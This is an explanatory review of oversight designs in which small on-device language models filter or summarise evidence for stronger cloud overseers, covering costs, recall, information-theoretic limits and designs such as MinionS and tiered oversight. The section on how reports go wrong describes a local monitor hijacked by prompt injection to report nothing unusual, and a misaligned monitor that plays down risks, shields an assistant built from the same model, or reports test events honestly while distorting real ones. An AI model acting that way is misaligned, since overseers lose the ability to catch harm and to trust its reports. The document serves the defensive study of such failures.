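# Oversight when weak on-device models report to stronger supervisory models

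## Why would a weak model stand between the evidence and its overseer?

Some AI systems split the work of monitoring a device between two language models. A small *local model* runs on the device, which might be a phone, a laptop or the processor beside a sensor. It reads the *raw evidence*, meaning the device's logs, files, screens or sensor readings, and sends a *report* to a much more capable model, the *overseer*, which usually runs in a data center. The report can be a summary, a score, an alert or a copied passage. The overseer judges what happened and whether anyone should act.

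Google's Chrome browser has used a version of this since 2025 against tech support scams, in which a web page displays a false virus warning to get money or remote access from the visitor. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), when a page does something typical of these scams, such as locking the keyboard, Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small model on the user's machine. Gemini Nano extracts security signals, such as the apparent purpose of the page. Chrome sends these to Google's Safe Browsing service, which combines them with other information about the site and decides whether the page is a scam. The division of labor is the same even if Safe Browsing is not a larger language model.

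The local model is weak because it has to fit on a small device. *As We May Search* (2026) lists Gemini Nano and Apple Intelligence among the systems already on consumer devices, and puts models of this class at 1 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) tested models of different sizes on everyday errands across simulated apps. No model under 5 billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the errands, and those under 2 billion completed none. A model with 12 billion completed 73%, but its weights alone need about 6 gigabytes of memory.

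Designers accept a weak model in this position for four reasons: cost, bandwidth, delay and privacy. Cloud providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Raw evidence takes up bandwidth, so the smallest devices in the design described in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) reduce their sensor readings to a few statistics before sending them. Rüb and Gerhards also estimate that a round trip to the cloud adds 100 to 500 milliseconds, which is too long for a motor that has to stop at once. A cloud model that watches a phone receives every screen, and *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that these include payments, messages and medical records.

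Delay is often the weakest of these reasons. Zhang and colleagues built a small model that checks each action of an AI assistant on a phone before it goes through. On a phone chip, each check took a median of 4.7 seconds, against 5.1 seconds for a cloud model, so running locally saved very little time. Privacy is the hardest reason to remove, because cheaper tokens and faster networks don't make it more private to send data off the device. It also conflicts most directly with oversight, because the overseer can't see details that stay on the device to protect the user. *Escalation* means passing an event up for closer examination instead of closing it locally, and every escalation gives up some of the money and privacy that the arrangement saved.

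Chrome's engineers also used an on-device model because the evidence sometimes appears only on the user's device. Bawa and colleagues found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, and that some sites show security crawlers different content than they show users.

### A firm with 10,000 laptops

Suppose a firm gives its staff 10,000 laptops, each with an AI assistant that can read mail, open files and run commands. A small model on the same laptop reads the assistant's activity log and reports to an overseer in the cloud. Together the small models read 1,000,000 events a day (100 per laptop), of which 100 are harmful.

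In one of the 100 cases, someone asks an assistant to send the payroll file to an outside accountant. The firm's rules require the finance director's approval, so the assistant searches the mailbox, finds a message granting approval and sends the file. An outsider wrote that message, using an address that differs from the director's by one letter. The log contains the message's text, arrival time and sender address, as well as the command that sent the file.

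Such logs exist. Elastic, a search and security software company, has published a method for recording every action that the coding assistant Cursor takes through its tools, and has rolled it out to its own staff. It is also plausible that harm is as rare as the example assumes. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. An alert is not the same as a harmful event, and each session contains many events, so the guess of one harmful event in 10,000 may well be too high.

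Cost alone would not force this firm to rely on local models. If an average event fills 1,000 tokens of log, a day's events come to a billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that is $50,000 a day, or $5 per laptop. Reading them would probably cost less, since *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a token that a model writes at one to five times the price of a token it reads. For a large enterprise, though, Nicolas Grislain of the monitoring company Datadog estimates that scoring every security event with a frontier model could cost tens of millions of dollars a day.

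### What the local model does

A local model can do three jobs, and a single system may combine them.

*Filtering* determines which events the stronger model sees at all. Datadog is testing its own filtering pipeline with a few customers, although the filter does not run on users' devices. A model of about 97 million parameters scores each event by how surprising it is, given the events before it. Grislain writes that out of 10 billion events a day, only some 10,000, or one in a million, go on to a stronger model for investigation.

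*Summarizing* determines what information the overseer receives about an event that the weak model does report. Gemini Nano's signals are summaries. For the payroll event, a summary might read "Sent payroll file to accountant after finance director's approval." The overseer could request more detail about the event, but the summary omits the odd letter in the address.

In *answering*, the overseer directs the work and the local model looks things up, as in the Minions system, where a cloud model questions a local one that holds the documents. Radovič and colleagues have a cloud model write a program that runs on the device and asks the local model single, narrow questions. If the data do not contain the answer, the local model has to report that instead of inventing one. Small models are much better at this than at running errands. When the answer had to take a fixed form, such as yes or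 no, a number or a choice from a list, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as a 9-billion-parameter one in 91.6% of cases.

Having the weak model answer questions helps only if the overseer knows what to ask. Grislain makes this point about searching logs, which "finds only what you already know to look for". An overseer that asks for the exact address behind the approval will get the decisive fact, but it must already doubt the approval to ask.

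### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a filter or an overseer separates harmful events from harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of truly harmful events that it catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Suppose the firm's local models escalate 90 of the 100 harmful events, and along with them 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Then

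recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

false positive rate = 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%

At a false positive rate of 1%, the overseer receives 10,089 events, of which 90, fewer than one in a hundred, are harmful. At a rate of 0.1%, the same 90 would arrive with about 1,000 false alarms, and at 0.01%, with about 100.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through nearly the same case. In its example, a small computer installation produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two break-ins leave traces in 20 of them. If a detector catches all 20 but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. The false positive rate has to drop to one in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are genuine. Axelsson worried that a human security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A supervisory model does not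 tire in that way, but each false alarm still uses tokens and sends some employee's private data to the cloud.

Zhang and colleagues' phone guard, a small model, intercepted 76.2% of the violations in a test built on 210 staged attacks. It intervened too early in 5.2% of cases, down from 58.6% before training. These results do not carry over directly to the firm, because the guard blocks actions itself rather than reporting to a supervisor, and staged attacks differ from ordinary traffic. A filter with the same recall would miss about 24 of the firm's 100 harmful events each day.

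### How reports go wrong

Harmful events can drop out of reports, or arrive in misleading form, for quite different reasons.

The most common reason is *honest loss*, in which the local model leaves something out or gets it wrong without any attack or intent to deceive. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile word game, describes output that stops partway through and output that is perfectly formatted but contains the wrong values. The wrong values are worse for an overseer because nothing about the report looks broken. A local model can also miss evidence because it holds only a short stretch of history, and Zhang and colleagues note that safety decisions often depend on something that happened many steps earlier. If a forged approval arrives on Monday and a file is sent out on Thursday, a model that reads only the last few entries won't connect the two.

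A *compromised* local model is one whose reports an outside attacker controls. The attacker may have taken over the laptop. An easier route is to plant text where the local model will read it, with instructions to report nothing unusual. This is called prompt injection, and Bawa and colleagues list it among the possible exploits for which they were still exploring solutions. The forged approval fools the assistant but does not by itself compromise the local model, which may still describe it accurately. The number of laptops an attacker needs to blind the overseer to the whole firm depends on how the overseer combines reports.

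A *misaligned* local model distorts its reports because of goals or biases it learned. For example, its training may have penalized false alarms so heavily that it plays down anything doubtful, or it may be lenient toward an assistant built from the same model. This can happen without an attacker, and the errors tend to be in one direction.

The overseer may receive the same uneventful report in all three cases, but testing is more informative for some than for others. The firm can measure honest loss by planting known harmful events and counting how many the model reports. That average does little to predict how many events the overseer will see when an attacker picks which ones to hide. A misaligned model might report planted events faithfully and distort the real ones, if it can tell them apart. The failures also spread differently. If all 10,000 laptops run the same local model, every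 laptop has the model's blind spots and learned biases from the first day, whereas an attacker who cannot reach the shared software has to compromise laptops one at a time.

### A strong judge with a poor view

Research on supervising AI has mostly dealt with evaluators who lack ability rather than evidence. This problem is called *scalable oversight*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed those of the evaluator. For example, someone with no training in mathematics who has to grade an AI's proof can see all of it but can't follow it. The firm's overseer could follow the proof if it were given the whole thing, but it receives only one line about it.

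Whether the stronger model can see the evidence itself affects which results carry over. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. The weak model could solve only 40% of the problems on its first try, but its comments raised the strong model's score from 71.67% to 75%. That is a gain of only two problems, so it is weak evidence. Weak comments might help there because the strong model has the full problem in front of it and can disregard a bad hint. An overseer that has only the weak model's report can't check it against the evidence.

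Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states a short lemma that judgment is bounded by perception. If *P(s)* is what a judge perceives of a situation *s*, then any verdict the judge computes from that perception has the form *f(s) = g(P(s))*. Two situations that look the same, with *P(s) = P(s′)*, therefore get the same verdict, *f(s) = f(s′)*. Suppose the local model writes the same line about a payroll transfer with a genuine approval and one with a forged approval. An overseer with only that line to go on has to clear both or flag both. A more capable overseer has a better *g* and may know to flag all such transfers, which raises both recall and the false positive rate, but it cannot pick out the forged one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, report a similar effect. Strong models almost always caught forged records when they read the files themselves,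 but missed them far more often when a weaker model did the reading.

Work on scalable oversight has also run into the missing-evidence problem, usually as one difficulty among several. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people cannot give informative feedback on examples that leave out part of the situation. In some experiments, a judge hears a single adviser argue for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges in this setting made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and that judges did better when two advisers argued opposite sides. The firm's overseer has no second adviser, because only one model on each laptop has read the log.

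## How do current systems divide the reading between device and cloud?

Researchers have mostly paired local and cloud models to answer questions and carry out tasks cheaply, not to catch wrongdoing. Their designs still determine two things that matter to an overseer: who chooses which raw evidence reaches the stronger model, and what information the stronger model receives when the local model *abstains*, meaning it declines to answer because its text doesn't contain the answer.

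No single design has prevailed. *When Cloud Agents Meet Device Agents* (Rainone, Belli et al., 2026) adapted two existing architectures so that device and cloud models could share the work. The best design depended heavily on the task, and spending more on the frontier model did not consistently improve the results.

### Minion: a free conversation

In their Minions work, Narayan and colleagues present two protocols, Minion and MinionS. In Minion, the local and cloud models both receive the question, but only the local model receives the document. The two then exchange messages freely until the cloud model gives a final answer.

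The cloud model writes the questions, and the local model selects and words the facts in each reply, so the local model largely determines what information the cloud model receives. The local model can abstain by replying in the chat that it found nothing, and the cloud model can then rephrase the question or move on.

Narayan and colleagues tested both protocols on three sets of questions about long documents: FinanceBench (financial reports), LongHealth (medical records), and QASPER (scientific papers). The cloud model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the local models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. To calculate costs, they priced the cloud model's tokens at January 2025 rates and treated the local model as free.

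With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the device, Minion answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, for less than a cent each. GPT-4o, given the whole document, answered 72.4% correctly, for 23 cents each. Narayan and colleagues describe this as 87% of the frontier model's performance at about a thirtieth of the cost. The ratio slightly overstates Minion's contribution, because the Llama model answered 44.4% correctly without help. From that baseline, Minion closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models.

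To find out what went wrong in the rest, they read the conversations. GPT-4o often gave the local model complicated instructions about long stretches of text. They then tested the two difficulties separately, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on simple extraction tasks:

- **Multi-step instructions.** Splitting an instruction with several parts into separate requests raised the model's performance by 56 points.
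- **Long contexts.** Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered its performance by 13%.

Both weaknesses would matter in the firm with 10,000 laptops. An overseer might give a local model three instructions at once about a long log: find every file that left the firm today, check who approved each one, and list any approval from an unfamiliar address.

### MinionS: small jobs written by the cloud model

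MinionS avoids both weaknesses by giving the local model only short texts and single instructions. It works in a loop:

1. The cloud model has the question but not the document. It writes a short Python program, which the device runs. The program cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with an instruction, such as to extract the total revenue for fiscal year 2015 and to abstain if the figure is not there. A program of fewer than fifteen lines can create hundreds of these jobs.
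2. The local model works through the jobs in parallel. For each one it either abstains or returns an explanation, a citation and an answer. Software on the device deletes the abstentions and sends everything else to the cloud.
3. The cloud model combines the answers and judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, it writes another program, which can use the earlier answers, for example to look more closely at a promising chunk. After a set number of rounds it has to give a final answer.

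The table gives the average accuracy over the three benchmarks, and the cloud cost per question.

| System | Local model | Accuracy | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | none | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Local model alone | Llama, 8 billion | 44.4% | $0 |
| Local model alone | Llama, 3 billion | 21.3% | $0 |
| Local model alone | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.0% | $0 |
| Minion | Llama, 8 billion | 63.0% | $0.008 |
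| Minion | Llama, 3 billion | 51.8% | $0.010 |
| Minion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 23.6% | $0.028 |
| MinionS | Llama, 8 billion | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| MinionS | Llama, 3 billion | 66.2% | $0.052 |
| MinionS | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 67.6% | $0.039 |

With the larger Llama model, MinionS reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of its cost. More surprisingly, changing only the protocol, from Minion to MinionS, raised accuracy with the Qwen model from 23.6% to 67.6%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under MinionS also beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama model under Minion. How the cloud model divided the work mattered at least as much as the local model's capability.

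Accuracy rose, up to a point, when the device did more work and sent more to the cloud. Cutting a document into chunks of 5 pages instead of 100 added 11.7 points and made the cloud model read 2.4 times as much. Raising the number of instructions per round from 1 to 16 added up to 14 points and doubled how much it read. Using more than 16 instructions made the results worse. The results also got worse when the local model answered each job more than 16 times, because the cloud model could no longer pick out the right answer from the noise.

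In MinionS, the cloud model controls the questions and how the program splits the document, while the local model judges whether each chunk contains anything relevant. The device deletes the local model's abstentions. This makes sense when the task is to find one revenue figure, since most pages of an annual report don't mention it, but in monitoring it would hide important information. For example, a job might ask whether any approval in a chunk of log came from an outside address, and the local model might overlook an odd letter in an address that resembles the finance director's. It would then abstain, the device would delete the abstention, and the cloud model would receive exactly what it would have received from a clean chunk. The required citation doesn't help, because only positive answers include one. Even then, someone would have to check the citation against the log, because the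 local model wrote it and the passage may not exist.

A device can also choose passages without a language model. Narayan and colleagues tried keyword search on FinanceBench, sending GPT-4o the chunks that best matched the question. GPT-4o did better with 50 or more chunks than with the full report. The same approach did worse than MinionS at summarizing novels, where the relevant material is spread throughout the book. Copied passages help an overseer because they preserve the exact wording, including details such as a wrong letter in an address.

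### How capable are local models now?

GPT-4o, the Llama models and Qwen2.5 in these tests all date from 2024, so the accuracy figures are old. Narayan and colleagues estimated that MinionS would have scored 26% with the best models available in 2023 and 66% with those available at the start of 2025. Both local and cloud models have improved since. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan estimate that open models people can run on their own hardware now trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. They consider chat and simple retrieval nearly solved locally, but say cloud models are still better for browsing and coding tasks. They also build software for local AI, and have since extended the protocol with Secure Minions, which hides the exchange from the cloud provider.

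The largest measurement, *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), is a little older. It tested more than 20 models that can run on local hardware on about a million standalone questions. The title refers to accuracy divided by power consumption, which improved 5.3-fold in two years, more because of better models than better chips. The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of the questions successfully, compared with 48.7% for the best of 2024 and 71.3% for the best of 2025. On chat questions, a reply counted as a success if another model judged it at least as good as a much larger open model's.

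The same work also reports a higher figure, 88.7%, but this is the share of questions that at least one of the 20-odd models answered correctly. To reach it, a device would have to store all of the models and choose the right one for each question in advance.

The 71.3% also comes from a machine that few people own. GPT-OSS-120B ran on an Apple M4 Max, and it needs a version with enough memory to hold its 120 billion parameters, though it uses only a small part of them for each token. On an iPhone 16 Pro, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracies between 28.5% and 42.5%. The most accurate model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, took 92 seconds per question. Storing its parameters less precisely cut the time to 37 seconds and the accuracy to 38.0%. A "local model" can therefore be a fairly strong reader on an expensive workstation or a weak and slow one on a phone, and a firm's laptops probably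 fall in between.

Small models do better when another system has already found the right text. In *As We May Search*, search software on a laptop picked the five most relevant passages for each question, and a small local model read them and answered. The best of four local models came within 4 points of GPT-4o mini, a cheap cloud model, on one measure of answer quality. Only 147 questions had reference answers, so the 4-point gap is imprecise.

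The smallest models can fail to format a message correctly even when they are given its contents. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on *tool calls*, the structured messages with which a model asks software to do something. Each of the 100 prompts named the tool and gave every value to fill in, so the model had little to do but copy them into a correctly formatted object. The best model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded 79% of the time. A Qwen2.5 model a third of that size reached 72% when it always chose the likeliest next token, and 32% when it sampled at random among likely ones. The other three models never got above 7%.

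Even those scores depend on repair software that strips stray text from around the object. Of 1,000 raw replies, only 5 were valid without repair. Software could easily detect most of the 658 failures in this test, since the repair software couldn't parse 588 of them and only 3 had the right structure with a wrong value. Wrong values would probably make up a larger share of the failures if the models had to find the values themselves.

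The result is close to a worst case. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, some were not trained to follow instructions, and Shahriar and Mastoi did not use the standard techniques that force a model's output into a valid format.

### A cloud-written program with a local reader

In the October 2026 design from Radovič and colleagues, software rather than the small model handles nearly all the structure. Ordinary code calls the local model as if it were a function, and software around the model builds the prompt, checks the reply and converts it into whatever form the program needs, such as a number or a yes or no.

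Suppose a user asks an assistant to repay a friend, Kristin, for groceries, and the amount is somewhere in their text messages. The device sends this request to the cloud model, which picks the apps involved and writes a program. The program finds Kristin's contact, fetches the conversation, makes the payment and sends a confirmation. Only one of its 17 steps, working out from the messages how much the user owes, needs a language model. For that step, the program gives the conversation to the local model with a single question to answer with a number, so the conversation never leaves the device.

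Radovič and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, the same simulated phone errands that small models had mostly failed when working alone. With the best of three cloud models, programs without a local reader completed 45.8% of the standard errands. Adding a 9-billion-parameter local reader raised that to 60.7%. The same cloud model completed 81.0% when it read all the user's data itself. On a harder set of errands, the three figures were 36.2%, 41.5% and 59.2%. Keeping the data on the device lowered the completion rate by about 20 points. A stronger local reader might not close that gap, since a 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 9-billion one on the standard errands.

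The cloud model's program determines which data the local model reads and what it has to answer. But if the program runs without an error, it sends nothing back to the cloud. This suits an assistant that protects its user's privacy, but an overseer would need the program to send back its findings.

Abstentions get far more attention here than in MinionS. When the local model can't find the answer, the program normally stops with a "not found" error. The cloud model receives the error with a rough cause, such as an ambiguous question or insufficient context, and writes a new program. It has five attempts. If the program marks a question as optional, an abstention produces an empty value and the program continues.

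When the local reader found nothing, the cloud model received a "not found" error with no explanation of why. After such an error, the next program hit the same type of error 55.6% of the time, while no other type recurred more than 35.6% of the time. A fuller explanation might help, but it would have to draw on the private text that the design is meant to keep on the device. Some of that text already leaks, since 12 of the 2,917 errors in the harder set carried content such as messages or notes to the cloud.

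### Tiered Agentic Oversight: passing a case upward

In the three designs so far, the cloud model starts the work and sends questions down. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), cases start at the bottom and move up, a process modeled on how a hospital passes a difficult case from nurse to physician to specialist. The system checks medical questions and AI answers for safety. All its agents are large hosted models, so no device is involved, but its escalation rules are more explicit than those of the other designs.

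One model selects the medical roles that a case needs, and another assigns each role to one of three tiers. Every agent that reviews the case returns four things:

- a risk level: low, medium, high or critical
- its confidence, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning in words
- a yes-or-no flag that recommends escalation

A case can move up if any one agent in the tier raises the flag, or if the tier agrees to escalate after a discussion. The tier above may then decline it, in which case it returns to the lower tier with feedback. As a rule:

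escalate = (any agent's flag OR the tier's joint flag) AND the higher tier accepts

Being able to decline events would help the firm's overseer, which would otherwise receive about 10,000 a day, nearly all of them harmless. It also adds a second point at which a harmful event can be missed. The danger depends on what the higher tier has read when it declines. In this system, the higher tier can examine the case itself as well as the lower tier's opinion. In the laptop case, an overseer that declined an event after reading only a one-line summary would have no way to tell if that summary was wrong.

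Agents in this system have no separate way to abstain. An unsure agent can report low confidence, but the higher tiers review a case only if an agent flags it. A final model still reads every case, along with the agents' opinions, before it gives a verdict. The lower tiers therefore control which cases the higher tiers review, but they can't hide evidence from the final model. A firm that copied this final review would have to upload the log for every event, which would defeat the purpose of using local models.

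Confidence was a poor guide to when a case needed more attention. The system could also ask a human clinician to step in, and Kim and colleagues found that it often did so when its agents were more than 90% confident, mainly because they rated the risk as high or critical. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) instead escalates on uncertainty. A gateway estimates a small model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The gateway keeps confident answers local, sends very uncertain or risky questions to the cloud, and consults two more small models on those in between.

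About a quarter of the questions in the test went to the cloud. When a small model is confident and wrong, the question stays on the device unless a separate check marks it as risky. The vote among the small models was also a weak check. It accepted any answer with at least 30% of the total weight, so three models that disagreed completely would still have settled the question locally, because one of their answers would have at least a third of the weight.

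Kim and colleagues' system beat ten other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it led the runner-up by 4.9 points on medical triage and 4.0 on resisting harmful medical prompts. Its lead on a test of health knowledge was only 0.7 points, well within random variation.

They also varied which tier got the strongest models. Putting them in the lowest tier was nearly as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, while putting the weakest models there was noticeably less safe. A system with small models on laptops and a strong one in the cloud has to use the worse order, because the laptop can't hold the strong model. In another experiment, removing the lowest tier did more damage than removing either of the others, but this comparison is less convincing because it took out three agents from the lowest tier and only one from the highest.

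In the other experiment, they told some agents to rate risks as low, make excuses for inaction and avoid escalating. Safety fell steadily as the share of such agents grew, although it stayed higher than in two competing systems. Each case had several reviewers, so an honest agent could still report the risk, whereas each of the firm's laptops has only one reviewer.

### From answering questions to catching harm

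Apart from some of Kim and colleagues' tests, these experiments measured how often cooperative models completed a task, using material that nobody had arranged to fool the model reading it. None of them measured recall on harmful events, so MinionS's 97.9% is not an estimate of the share of break-ins that a similar system would catch.

That figure is a ratio of two averages, 70.9% and 72.4%, which don't show what kinds of questions account for the small difference. If MinionS did worse mainly on questions where the decisive passage was easy to overlook, it would handle forged approvals much less well than the average suggests.

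Harmful events are also far rarer than answers in a benchmark. Each FinanceBench question was written to have an answer in the report, but only one in every 10,000 events in the firm is harmful. A local model that abstained on every event would therefore be right 99.99% of the time and catch no harm. A test of detection would have to score the harmful events separately.

The estimates of cost savings depend on a similar assumption. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions, with software choosing between local models and a large cloud model. Software that chose correctly 80% of the time cut the cost by 59% without lowering answer quality, because the simulation sent every misrouted question to the cloud model. A monitoring system can't send all its misrouted events to the cloud, since nothing marks the ones its local model has wrongly closed.

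## How much of the evidence can survive a report?

MinionS and similar systems differ in which model picks the evidence, but in most of them the stronger model judges from a report. Information theory limits what the stronger model can learn from that report, however capable it is. The theory also explains how a report can preserve half of a log and still be useless for detecting harm.

### Mutual information

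Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question with a nearly certain answer has much less. The technical name for this uncertainty is *entropy*, written H. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability p, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let Y stand for the truth about an event (harmful or harmless) and Z for the report on it. The *mutual information* between them is the average amount by which reading the report reduces uncertainty about the truth:

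I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the report. Mutual information is zero if the report is unrelated to the truth and equals H(Y) if the report always settles the question.

In the firm with 10,000 laptops, one event in 10,000 is harmful, so H(Y) is about 0.0015 bits per event, or roughly 1,470 bits for a million events if the harmful ones are scattered at random. A perfect list of the day's harmful events would therefore fit, in principle, into about 184 bytes. The firm has more than enough bandwidth for that, but its local models can't reliably identify which events belong on the list. If they send one yes-or-no flag per event, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the million flags carry only about 550 of the 1,470 bits.

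### The data processing inequality

A verdict about the payroll transfer comes at the end of a chain:

truth → raw evidence → report → verdict

Each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it. For any such chain, the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(truth; verdict) ≤ I(truth; report) ≤ I(truth; raw evidence)

No processing of the report, by any overseer, can add information about the truth that the report lacks.

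The proof is short. Call the raw evidence X. Someone who already has the log learns nothing more about the truth from the report, because the local model wrote the report from the log alone. The information in the log and the report together is therefore just the information in the log. Counting the same total in the other order, with the report first and the log second, gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

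The last term is the information the report lost. Someone who had read the report could still learn this much from the log, so the term can't be negative.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language models. They show that the best possible error rate with the full text is at least as low as the best possible rate with a summary. This is because a reader with the full text could write the same summary, apply any rule for reaching a verdict from it, and make the same mistakes as a reader who had only the summary.

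The inequality applies only if the overseer has no other access to the evidence, though it can have general knowledge, such as how common forged approvals are. Access to a copy of the message on the firm's mail server would violate this condition, because the copy shows the sender's address whatever the local model wrote. A follow-up question also helps, since the local model goes back to the log to answer it. The overseer is then limited by what the report and the answer together contain, which may be more than the report alone contained.

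A local model might keep a running summary of the day and rewrite it after each batch of events. Each version is then a summary of a summary, and each rewrite can lose more of the evidence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what six models lost when one agent handed over rules it had worked out to the next. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of methods for shrinking a model's memory, similarly describes errors that grow faster than the number of rewrites if the original text is gone but stay flat if the system can retrieve it. The firm therefore has good reason to keep the full log on the laptop, even if nobody normally reads it.

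### Two facts and a one-bit report

Suppose a log holds only two facts. An approval names one of two accountants, A or B, and a command sends the payroll file to one of them. A and B are equally likely in each case, and the two facts are independent. Harm occurred only if the file went to the accountant the approval didn't name.

| Approval names | File went to | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | no |
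| A | B | yes |
| B | A | yes |
| B | B | no |

The log contains two bits, one for each fact. A report of only the name in the approval preserves one bit but gives the overseer no information about harm, because the chance of harm is 50% both before and after reading it. A report of only whether the two names match also preserves one bit, but it lets the overseer determine with certainty whether there is harm.

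Because the log determines whether harm occurred, the information a report preserves splits into two parts:

I(log; report) = I(truth; report) + I(log; report | truth)

This is 1 = 0 + 1 for the report that gives a name and 1 = 1 + 0 for the report that compares the names. Two reports can therefore preserve the same amount of evidence but differ in how relevant that evidence is.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek built a theory on this distinction in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). They define the relevant information in a signal as what it reveals about another variable, and look for a short code that keeps as much of that information as possible. To use the method, someone has to choose the other variable. Without information that the comparison matters, a local model has no basis for reporting it over either name.

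Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested nearly the same puzzle on language models, with the two facts split between two models. One model knew which of two connectors a customer had ordered, and the other knew which one had been delivered. Each model could honestly report only a 50% chance of a match, whatever it saw, so the two reports together revealed nothing about whether the connectors matched.

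In a harder version, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. When the models reported probabilities and a formula combined them, the answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When software passed on the facts instead, a model reading them got all 60 right. Always answering "incompatible" would have done about as well as the formula, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the rules of the task.

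Probabilities work much better when each piece of evidence bears on the truth by itself. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three sensors each detected a machine fault correctly 70% of the time, and their errors were independent. The right way to combine such reports is to multiply the odds:

joint odds = (product of the separate odds) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of reports. If a fault is as likely as not beforehand and all three sensors indicate one, the odds are (7/3)³, or a 93% chance of a fault. With two Qwen3.5 models, this formula gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

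A suspicion score from the local model is therefore enough for the overseer to detect some kinds of harm but useless for detecting others. The forged approval is hard to detect this way because the odd letter in the sender's address looks wrong only next to the finance director's real address. If the two addresses fall in different chunks of the log, even an honest local model may score both chunks as harmless, and no way of combining the scores will reveal the mismatch. An overseer that received both addresses could compare them.

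### How much do small models preserve?

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much information a small model's summary carries. The small model, called the *compressor*, summarizes a long text, and a larger model, called the *predictor*, answers a question from the summary alone. The compressors were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The predictors included GPT-4o and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

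They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Text to summarize | Did the compressor see the question? |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | invented patient records of 5,000 to 7,000 words | yes |
| FinanceBench | 21,500-token extracts from company filings | yes |
| QASPER | scientific papers of up to 16,000 tokens | yes |
| WildChat | ten past chatbot conversations per constructed user | no |
| FineWeb | web pages of 15,000 to 28,000 tokens | in some tests |

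Nobody can calculate the mutual information between a document and its summary exactly, because that would require the probability of the summary across all possible documents. He and colleagues estimate it from a sample. On LongHealth, the compressor wrote 20 summaries for each of 20 documents. A language model then calculated how probable each summary was given its own document, and how probable it was on average across all 20:

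estimate = average of log [ p(summary | its own document) / average p(summary | each document) ]

The small compressors sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from another family usually did the calculation. Using a different model for this calculation moved all the estimates up or down together but didn't change the trends.

This estimate can never exceed log N for N documents. Suppose a summary is plausible for its own document and extremely implausible for the other 19. The average in the denominator is then about one twentieth of the numerator, so the estimate is about log 20, or 4.3 bits. An estimate of 20 bits would require more than a million documents. Other methods have a similar limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any high-confidence lower bound can grow only in proportion to the logarithm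 of the number of samples.

In effect, the estimate measures how easily a reader could match a summary to its document among the 20, which is a poor guide to whether the summary preserves evidence of harm. "Sent payroll file to accountant after finance director's approval" would be easy to match among 20 ordinary events, so it would score near the maximum. Mentioning the odd letter in the address would barely raise the score, although it is the only detail that matters.

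The estimate did track performance on ordinary questions. On FineWeb, the correct answers were less surprising to a model when the summaries were estimated to carry more information, with a correlation of −0.84.

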